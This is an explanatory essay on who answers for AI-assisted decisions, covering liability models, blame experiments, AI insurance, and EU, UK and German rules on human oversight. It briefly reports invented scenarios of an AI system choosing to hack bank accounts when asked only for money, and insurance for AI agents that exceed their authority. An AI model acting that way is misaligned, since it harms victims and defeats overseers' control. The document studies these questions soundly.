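The table treats the AI system's accuracy as fixed, although its developer could improve it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes both the developer and an expert who uses the system. The expert, such as a physician or an architect, must choose between a safe option and a risky one that may injure somebody else. The AI system recommends one of them, but when it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but buyers can't see whether it has. The expert can pay to check each recommendation, but the check exposes only some hallucinations.

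If the law makes the expert pay for any harm, she takes all of it into account and checks the system's recommendation exactly when the benefit justifies the effort. The developer then has no reason to improve the system, because it pays for none of the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. If the law makes the developer pay, the developer invests in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to check, and one who cares little about her reputation follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

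De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user liable can be the better rule only if it leads her to check the system. Once the system is accurate enough that nobody would check it under either rule, making the developer liable is better because it at least leads to further improvements in the system. In an arrangement like the insurer's, a physician who signs sixty denials an hour and is personally liable for them provides no check, and placing the liability there reduces the developer's incentive to improve the software.

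A good checker can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. In the model, a liable developer improves accuracy until further improvement would cost more than it saves in damages. If the user catches 80 percent of hallucinations, each improvement saves the developer only a fifth as much as it would if nobody checked. The user's checking therefore partly replaces accuracy that the developer would otherwise have paid for.

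The model also covers a compromise in which the user escapes liability by proving that she checked. Users then check too much, sometimes only to shift the blame. Physicians respond to the same incentive when they open a record so that the computer will log that they did.

De Chiara and colleagues offer no data, and they assume that the user can pay for the harm, which the junior employee can't. They cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that making manufacturers cover whatever users can't pay may be desirable. De Chiara and colleagues' result also depends on the accuracy of the developer's software being hidden. If everyone could observe it, buyers would pay for accuracy, and making the user liable would give both sides the right incentives. A trustworthy public test of the software could strengthen the case for holding the insurer that uses it liable, even though people usually discuss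 testing as a substitute for human responsibility.

### Whom people blame

Lawmakers can decide who pays for a mistake, but not whom the public blames. Researchers have studied blame by describing invented accidents to people and asking them to rate everyone involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with a total of about 1,800 people. Each participant read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay. The story didn't indicate which member had caused it.

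Participants assigned responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more for the employee. In every experiment, they gave the employee more responsibility for work done with an AI system than for work done with a colleague, by 7 to about 14 points. This held when they imagined being the employee. In the first experiment, people rated their own responsibility at 48 when they had worked with an AI system and 41 when they had worked with a colleague. The shift was nearly the same for a filing error that only made another team work overtime as for falsified financial information.

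Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI system as less free to choose, and so put more of the blame on the human. In the experiment that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for selective analysis, but the same result in four samples is reassuring. A more serious limitation is that the slider had room for only two parties, so participants could not blame the bank that paired an employee with the software or the company that made the software.

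*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports different results. In its five experiments, British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated how much they blamed each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, participants rated the user 87 and the system 47. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose hacking, they rated the user 50 and the system 74. The ratings hardly changed when the system also chose the goal.

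People still judged humans more harshly for the same act. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a human decided to hack, blame for the human rose to about 94 and blame for the AI system fell to about 25. People also blamed a human who only followed an AI system's instruction to hack far more than they blamed the system.

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because participants in the hacking stories knew who had chosen the crime, while those in the loan stories had to guess. A physician who signs a denial did not choose the recommendation, but unlike the user who asked for money, she saw that particular decision and approved it. People would probably treat her more like a user who ordered the hacking than one who was surprised by it, though neither paper tested the effect of a reviewer's signature.

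Blame also depends on who else is mentioned. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, people rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI system. In another experiment, the researchers described the system as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. Blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Readers may therefore blame someone different if an investigator writes only that "the physician approved the AI's recommendation" than if the investigator also names the software company and the manager who set the quota.

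### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to individual signatures is that they shift blame onto people with little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

*In the loop, out of sync* provides the most direct evidence, although it was not designed to test Elish's idea. Both of its experiments, with 780 participants in total, used a case in which an AI system in a hospital wrongly classified a patient as low priority and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part once the system was running.

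People rated the nurse almost the same whether she approved every decision (in the loop) or only monitored the system (on the loop). Their ratings changed greatly when she was out of the loop, presumably because people see little reason to blame someone who had no part in the decision. A hospital that moves its nurses from approving every case to monitoring may therefore reduce their control without reducing the blame they face.

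The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital had met two conditions for meaningful control. The system had to respond to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and someone had to understand what it could and couldn't do. When the hospital failed to meet these conditions, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they still held the nurse about as responsible as when it met them, which is close to what Elish feared.

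The participants were recruited online and judged invented cases without the rules that courts follow. They also blamed the board, so the crumple zone gave the people at the top imperfect protection. Still, the results suggest that proof of bad design will not clear the person nearest the harm. This also affects the liability calculation, because a company that can let a physician absorb the public anger keeps more of its reputation after each error and has less reason to spend 50 on a check.

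A signature can still be fair if the physician has enough time and power to decide for herself. The objection applies when she has only a minute for each record, and it applies more strongly the more her employer profits from her speed.

### When a company or an insurer bears the loss

One way to avoid crumple zones is to make the company, not the individual, pay damages. The company chose the software, set the quota and can usually afford to pay. It can also buy insurance, which would compensate a patient even if the company fails.

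Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, since a fully insured company saves nothing by running the check. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to customers who run it, or by refusing to cover those who don't. To do either, it has to find out how often the system is wrong. Insurers often underwrite AI policies using simulated tests of how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. An insurer that must pay for errors has a stronger motive to count them properly than a consultant who gets a fee either way.

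In 2026, however, the market for this is small and many insurers are cutting back. Most policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and the broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls into this "silent" category. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions that let an insurer remove some or all generative AI claims from a business's general liability policy. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk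 Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who clarify their position on AI exclude it more often than they agree to cover it.

Some exclusions go much further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes one from the insurer Berkley that excludes any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. It also gives a medical example of how a sign-off may affect coverage. An AI note-taker inserts a made-up detail about a patient, the physician doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the physician read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and her professional liability policy should pay unless it excludes AI. If the detail went straight into a prescription without anyone reading it, it is unclear whether the policy would pay.

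*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, finds a similar problem with the insurance policies that cover a business's professional errors. These generally apply only if the business itself committed a wrongful act. A claimant will probably have to show both that an AI agent went out of control and that the business did not take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the damage.

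A human signature can therefore make a loss easier to insure even if it does nothing to prevent it. A hospital's lawyers might reasonably want a physician to read and approve each note so that any mistake counts as hers and fits existing policies. This advantage depends on how insurers happened to write those policies, and they can write new ones. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027 that covers AI agents when they exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Even so, Cowbell seems to expect that businesses will require approval for some actions.

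Limits on insurance cover are another obstacle. Munich Re, one of the largest companies that insure other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million. For a health insurer, that would cover 50 harms worth $1 million each. A faulty software update could cause many more, because it could miss the same kind of note in thousands of records in a week, while a tired physician might miss one. How much a policy pays can also depend on whether it treats those errors as one event or thousands, as Stewarts explains in its discussion of attacks by AI agents.

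Insurance for AI may develop as insurance for cyberattacks did. General policies once covered cyber losses by default. According to National Law Review, insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh makes its money by arranging insurance, so its objection is predictable, but insurers may still agree to cover AI to keep its clients' business. For now, a business that wants to replace human approval with an insurance policy will find it much easier to insure a limited product with a measurable error rate than a general promise to decide well.

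### What money cannot supply

Suppose the market matures and the stroke patient receives the full 1,000,000. She can pay for care and move to a flat without stairs. Her son still has no explanation and may never get one, because companies often settle claims without admitting fault. A court or regulator could demand an explanation from the company, but someone there would have to find out what happened and be willing to explain it plainly.

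People also care who gives the explanation. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked citizens to judge arrangements for holding someone to account when the public sector uses AI. The experiment varied who gave the account and who heard it, with three options for each. Citizens considered humans more legitimate account givers than AI systems, and the officials who used a system more legitimate than its developers. They preferred the account to be given to citizens rather than to political leaders or experts. The experiment concerned government, but if patients think the same way, the son would rather hear from someone at the insurer than from the software company's engineer, who may know more about the error.

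Censure is even harder to transfer. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mulligan's argument that victims can't simply choose to feel satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If Mulligan is right, fining the developer would not satisfy a patient who blames the machine, and a payment from an insurance company that had no part in the decision would satisfy her even less. Ungless and colleagues stress that there is little research on what would satisfy victims. Some may mostly want assurance that the same thing won't happen to anyone else.

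The loss of a licence provides that assurance, among other things. When a medical board suspends a careless physician, it protects her future patients and condemns what she did. A regulator with the right powers could protect people from software by ordering insurers to stop using it. This might protect far more people than a suspension, since the same software may handle claims for a whole country. But it would not express the same condemnation, because nobody's career ends when a company replaces a program.

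Ungless and colleagues report a proposal by two legal scholars, Abbott and Sarch, that companies designate a "responsible person" who would face liability for crimes committed by an AI system. This person would answer for the system without having to sign each of its decisions. Unlike the physician, a senior manager in that post could have the power to change the software, slow it down or switch it off. She could also have a salary and reputation large enough for the threat of losing them to influence her. She could not tell the son from memory why his mother's claim failed, but she could order someone to find out. If a company instead gave the post to somebody with no power to stop the software, that person would only be a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they could not control.

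## Why it matters who has the authority to decide

When an insurer's software displays "deny" for the stroke patient's three weeks of rehabilitation, that output is only an assessment until someone with the authority to refuse her claim does so. The senior manager who answers for the software does not decide any patient's claim merely by holding that responsibility.

### Statements that change a person's status

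Most statements describe the world and are right or wrong whoever makes them. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the British philosopher J. L. Austin examined statements that change the world, which he called performative. Someone who says "I name this ship" at a launch gives the ship its name. This works only if the right person follows an accepted procedure in the right circumstances. Austin imagined a man who walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle on its bow and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship doesn't get that name, because nobody had chosen him to name it. Austin called this kind of failure a misfire, in which the words are void rather than false.

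A guilty verdict is performative too, but it also makes a claim about what happened. If the claim is false, the defendant remains convicted until someone with the power to overturn the verdict does so. The American philosopher John Searle explained in a 1975 essay that institutions need statements like this because people could argue about the facts forever. Someone must be able to end the argument so that the next step, such as a prison term or a payment, can begin. An arbitrator's view of a damaged camera becomes an award that a court will enforce, and a doctor's view of a patient becomes a diagnosis of record that an employer or a benefits office acts on. Where the rules require a doctor's certificate, an AI system's diagnosis, even if more accurate than a doctor's, has no more effect than the retired neurologist's signature on the denial letter.

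In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber asked why people accept such power. Some obey out of tradition and some follow an exceptional leader, but in a modern state people mostly obey an office. An official may command only what the rules of the office allow, and her successor inherits the same powers. Weber thought that a bureaucracy came closest to its ideal when officials kept love and hatred out of their work. Little in that description requires the official to be human. He noted that lawyers angrily rejected the picture of the judge as a slot machine that takes in files and fees and delivers a judgment with reasons. He suspected they were angry because a consistently bureaucratic court would come close to that picture.

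### Whether a rule could appoint a machine

Searle later reduced such institutions to the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Printed paper counts as money in a country whose people treat it as money. By the same formula, a legislature could decide that the output of an approved system counts as a decision. Australia's Migration Act has long let the responsible minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the minister's own.

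Without such a rule, a computer's output may have no legal effect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to excuse him from interest on his debt if he paid by a certain date, and he paid. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge disagreed, understandably, since a citizen can't tell from a letter whether an official went through that process.

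So a society can give a machine's output legal force. In the Australian arrangement, though, the program uses the powers of the minister's office but holds no office itself. An office brings duties as well as powers. A judge swears an oath, must step aside from a case that involves her brother, and can lose her post. A developer could program a system to decline cases that meet a definition of a conflict of interest, but a person would still have the duty to get that definition right. Searle's formula also requires people to accept the rule. A legislature can pass it quickly, but it will not last long if most people treat the machine's rulings as errors to work around.

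Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that conscience would also be missing, because people want a judge who can see where the legal reasoning leads and refuse to follow it. That is a real loss in the rare case where following the rules leads to something monstrous. But judges have also departed from the rules out of prejudice or irritation, and a judge with the power to refuse for good reasons can also refuse for bad ones.

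In some institutions, a machine writes the decision and a person gives it force. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, describes such a plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and evidence and recommends that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and, if she agrees, signs and issues it. If she disagrees, she revises the document, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The plan was to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Austin would have found nothing wrong with the referee's ruling, since the right person issues it by the right procedure. But a busy referee has a good reason to agree with the AI tool, because only disagreement leads to an investigation.

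Designers also make part of the decision before anyone opens the file. Ji points out that they translate need into a predicted cost and merit into a score, which involves value judgments. If the insurer's software measures progress in rehabilitation by how far a patient walks each day, it will record no progress for a patient who has relearned to swallow but walks no farther. The physician who signs the denial has the authority to reject that measure in a particular case, but she may never notice that somebody chose it.

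### Arguments for a human decider

The American psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known practical argument for caring about procedure. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed more than 1,500 Chicago residents about the police and the courts. He concluded that people obey the law more because they see the authorities as legitimate than because they fear punishment, and that legitimacy depends heavily on how fair the process seems, apart from its outcome. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews the research that followed. People rate a process as fairer if they can speak, even when their words have little effect on the result, because being asked to speak acknowledges them as members of the community. A sham hearing doesn't have this effect, because people must feel that someone listened. They also want reasons for the decision, especially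 when they lose.

If Tyler is right, an insurer or a court that replaces people with machines could save on salaries but face more appeals and disobedience. But the argument depends on how people react. If patients came to feel just as fairly treated by software, Tyler's research would give no reason to keep the physician.

Other writers think a hearing matters regardless of how people feel about it. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of settling things because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. A decider that can't respond to reasons would therefore not be adjudicating. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, bases the case for a hearing on dignity. Deciding what to do about a person is unlike deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view. In a passage that Chen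 and colleagues quote, he says that law treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present".

The Nation (2026) applies this thought to robot judges, which in its view only compute and can't make anyone feel listened to. In 2022, Chen and colleagues could still support such doubts with tests from 2017, in which a few distracting words cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75 percent to 7 percent. Current language models follow an argument far better, so the objection now has to be about what listening is. If the stroke patient mentions page 31 and the software changes its recommendation, one can say that it responded to her reason or that it processed another sentence. Experiments can show whether patients care about the difference, but not which description is right.

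Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, two American law professors, expected accuracy to become a weaker argument for human decision-makers as machines improved, so they looked for an argument that didn't depend on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy the people who make decisions should be open to the same kind of decision themselves. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that a neighbour might one day judge her. That knowledge makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals, and a machine can't share it, however well it predicts or explains.

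This argument supports juries well, but many other human deciders only weakly. A wealthy judge will probably never apply for the housing benefit she refuses. The insurer's physician could have a stroke, but her own health plan may be much more generous than her patient's. Role reversibility, taken seriously, would require the insurer to cover its reviewers under the policies they enforce. It might also be enough for the people who approve the software and its rules to live under them, as legislators live under their own laws. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want whoever makes the judgment to be subject to the same kind of judgment, so that substitute will not satisfy someone who shares their intuition.

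### Huq's case for a better decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers possible grounds for a legal right to a human decider. Humans might be more accurate than machines across the population. The person affected might have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons. A machine's decision might pay too little attention to reasons or to the individual, or it might harm other people. Huq finds that none of these grounds supports a general right. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) summarises his conclusion that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Chen and colleagues also quote his view that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

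Huq would replace it with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. A tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent chance of reoffending should reoffend. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that very few studies of these tools report calibration. At present, a defendant would therefore often lack the evidence to enforce Huq's right, although the right might force someone to produce it.

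Calibration is also a modest standard, because a tool that gave every defendant the average risk would meet it perfectly without helping a judge distinguish between them. So a court would also want to know how well the tool separates higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of this, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

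If software is right about exactly 95 percent of the denials it marks as 95 percent certain, it meets Huq's standard, but the stroke patient still can't know whether her denial is one of the wrong ones. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore argue for an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge an AI decision, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. Such a right would let the patient bring up page 31 without requiring a person to have made the original decision.

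Lobel (2024) sides with Huq more bluntly. In *Automation Rights*, she finds it puzzling that lawmakers most want to require a human where the stakes are highest, despite considerable evidence that automation works well in health care, transport and other high-stakes fields. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions do not justify using machines, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations. Both can be right about different decisions. Lobel's argument is strongest where somebody can later check the answer, as with a tumour on a scan. It is harder to apply to a sentence for manslaughter, because nobody can check whether the number of years was correct.

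### Experiments with human and AI judges

Chen and colleagues tested in 2020 and 2021 whether Americans see a machine's ruling as less fair than a human's. In their first experiment, 1,710 people each read one story in which a man named John Smith sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Each story also described how competent the human or algorithm was.

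On a seven-point fairness scale, people rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and so did a decision that people could trace step by step. The gap was somewhat larger for sentencing than for the refund, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People also rated a human judge's sentencing procedure about 1.4 points fairer than a human arbitrator's handling of the refund. The two stories differ in many ways, but the institution may matter more to people than whether a human decides.

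A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story and found that the human judge scored 0.58 points higher than the algorithm. A hearing and a traceable decision each added a little under 0.3 points for both the human and the algorithm, so an algorithm with both scored about the same as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter in practice because a court might be able to afford a machine hearing for everyone but a human hearing for only a few. But a human judge who also held a hearing and made a traceable decision would again be ahead by roughly the original amount.

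The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. The sense that the decider understood John accounted for 12 percent, and the sense that John had a chance to speak accounted for only 2 percent. If these estimates are right, the gap should shrink as people come to believe that machines are accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates rest on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. People doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though they had read that it predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy".

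Giving reasons seems to improve the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than letting people trace the steps. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, about a refugee who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Some participants saw no reasons, some saw only a reference to the applicable regulations or a list of the criteria, and some saw how the criteria applied to the particular case. Participants again rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones. Reasons about the particular case narrowed this gap and sometimes closed it, because they improved ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones. Such reasons also make a decision easier to dispute. If the insurer writes "no progress in walking since 3 May" instead of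 citing a paragraph of its policy, the stroke patient knows exactly which claim page 31 contradicts.

Courts rarely have to choose between a human judge and an algorithm, so the two experiments in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), with 7,651 participants in total, included a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This arrangement eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the human scrutinised the recommendation only minimally. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller online experiment with 264 people. Participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated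 a human and an AI deciding together about as fair as a human alone.

An earlier study suggests that people are not always so easily satisfied. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much a human contributed to decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated decisions by a machine alone as the least fair, and greater human involvement could raise the rating. Still, the newer and much larger experiments on judges give reason to doubt that public acceptance proves good oversight. People in all of these studies judged somebody else's case from a short description, and they might react differently if they were defendants watching a judge approve their own sentence in ten seconds.

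### When a human's judgment is the problem

A human decider adds legitimacy only if people trust human deciders, and many officials have learned that people don't. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that public officials came to rely so much on calculation because their position was weak. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to justify its dams and harbours to Congress while railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its choices. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Under repeated challenge, the engineers replaced their own judgment about benefits with increasingly uniform rules for calculating them. French state engineers, who belonged to a secure and respected elite, also calculated, but they had less need to limit their own discretion.

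Porter wrote that "objectivity lends authority to officials who have very little of their own." Sign-off is usually described the other way around, with a person lending authority to a machine. The insurer's physician works for the company that saves money when she denies a claim, and her patients know it. They may accept a denial more easily if she can point to published criteria and a tested system than if she says it was her professional opinion.

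The experiments show hints of the same pattern. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants considered human decisions less fair in policing than in the other areas. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the 2026 experiments on judges, reports a significantly smaller fairness gap among Black participants than among white participants. In the published version, human review closed the gap completely for white and for conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. One plausible reason is that human review is less reassuring to people who expect a human judge to treat them unfairly. The abstracts don't establish this, and the experiments weren't designed to test it.

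Thinking about human faults can also change how people compare AI with human decision-makers. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports on a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring from AI and from human recruiters, with the two questions in random order. Those asked about human recruiters first judged AI more favourably, and those asked about AI first were more critical of human recruiters. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that promoters of AI could exploit this by dwelling on human failings without showing that their own system is fair. The university gives no effect sizes, so the shift may be small. Worry about discrimination is also only one part of whether people accept a decision.

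*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) proposes that people who distrust other people transfer their trust to AI, which it calls "deferred trust". The researchers asked 55 Colombian students to choose an adviser for 30 situations, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The students chose an adult 35 percent of the time and an AI system such as ChatGPT 28 percent of the time. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often. The idea fits Porter's history, but the study is weak evidence for it because the sample was small, the researchers didn't vary the students' trust experimentally, and choosing whom to ask for advice is different from accepting a ruling.

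### A human or a hearing

People who say they want a human to decide may want a human as such, or they may want someone to listen to them and assume that only a human will. The first group should prefer a human who decides from the file alone to a machine that decides after a hearing, and the second group should prefer the reverse. Chen and colleagues' bail experiment included both arrangements, and the average rating for each can be calculated from their results.

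| Who decides on bail | If people only want a human | If people only want a hearing | Average fairness rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human, after a hearing | Fair | Fair | 4.95 |
| A human, from the file alone | Fair | Unfair | 4.59 |
| A machine, after a hearing | Unfair | Fair | 4.30 |
| A machine, from the file alone | Unfair | Unfair | 4.08 |

People evidently value both, and they value the human more. The experiments from 2026 also suggest this, since a judge who barely looks at a recommendation is unlikely to be listening to anyone. But these results don't establish a preference for humans as such, because participants also believed that the human was more accurate than the algorithm and may have preferred the judge for that reason.

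A better test would first give participants the same audited error rate for both deciders and check that they believed it. It would then vary who listens separately from who decides. In one version, a machine would decide, but a person would hear the objection and could send the case back. In another, a human would decide without reading the objection. If people still rated the human who hadn't read the objection as fairer, they would want a human for reasons that neither accuracy nor a hearing explains. If they preferred the machine with a listener, an insurer could satisfy them by having its physician hear objections by phone instead of signing decisions. The participants should include people who have just lost a real claim, because someone reading about John Smith has no case of their own to argue.

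## What laws and professional rules require a person to do

The European Union and more than a dozen American states require a person to be involved in certain automated decisions. Some of these rules require only that the affected person can reach a human after the decision. Others require a human to take part beforehand, to look at particular evidence or to reach an independent judgment. A physician who signs sixty denials an hour would comply with some of these rules but probably break others.

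### Europe's rule against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble, which the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) reproduces, gives the example of a website that automatically refuses a loan. A company may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human intervene. For health data, like the stroke patient's record, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial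 public interest.

European data protection authorities said in their joint guidelines of 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" after each automated decision. They want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had closed the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review hardly more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown how qualified those employees were.

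The *SCHUFA* case concerned a decision made by two companies. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score, it outlined its methods but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that the lender could not explain the score either, because it didn't have the information. OQ was in much the same position as the son who asked an insurer, a physician and a software company about his mother's fall.

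The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasons, which were that companies could get around Article 22 of the GDPR if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, and that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

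The *SCHUFA* ruling makes a person's signature on an automated recommendation much less useful as a legal defense. If a software company recommends 1,000 denials and the insurer's physician signs 990 of them, a court could treat the recommendations as the decisions. But the physician may have agreed so often because the recommendations were good, and the Court in *SCHUFA* did not say how much reliance is too much. It also ruled only on credit scores, so lawyers expect further disputes about other tools.

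In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise by the member states' governments appears to have dropped the change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

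### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

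Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. But when a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. A false match can lead to the arrest of someone who has never dealt with the system and has had no chance to object.

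These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For systems embedded in products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry. Until the duties apply, Europeans who lose a job or a loan because of an automated decision must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

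### Two national variations

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health data. The act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify further what that means.

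For ordinary loans, the UK has therefore largely replaced human involvement before the decision with human review after it. This suits applicants who mainly want a person to speak to. But they have to find any errors themselves, so an applicant who assumes the computer was right will never get a human to look at her case.

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, a public authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. With such a law, a computer may calculate a fee from a fixed table, but a person must decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. The rule applies to both favourable and unfavourable decisions.

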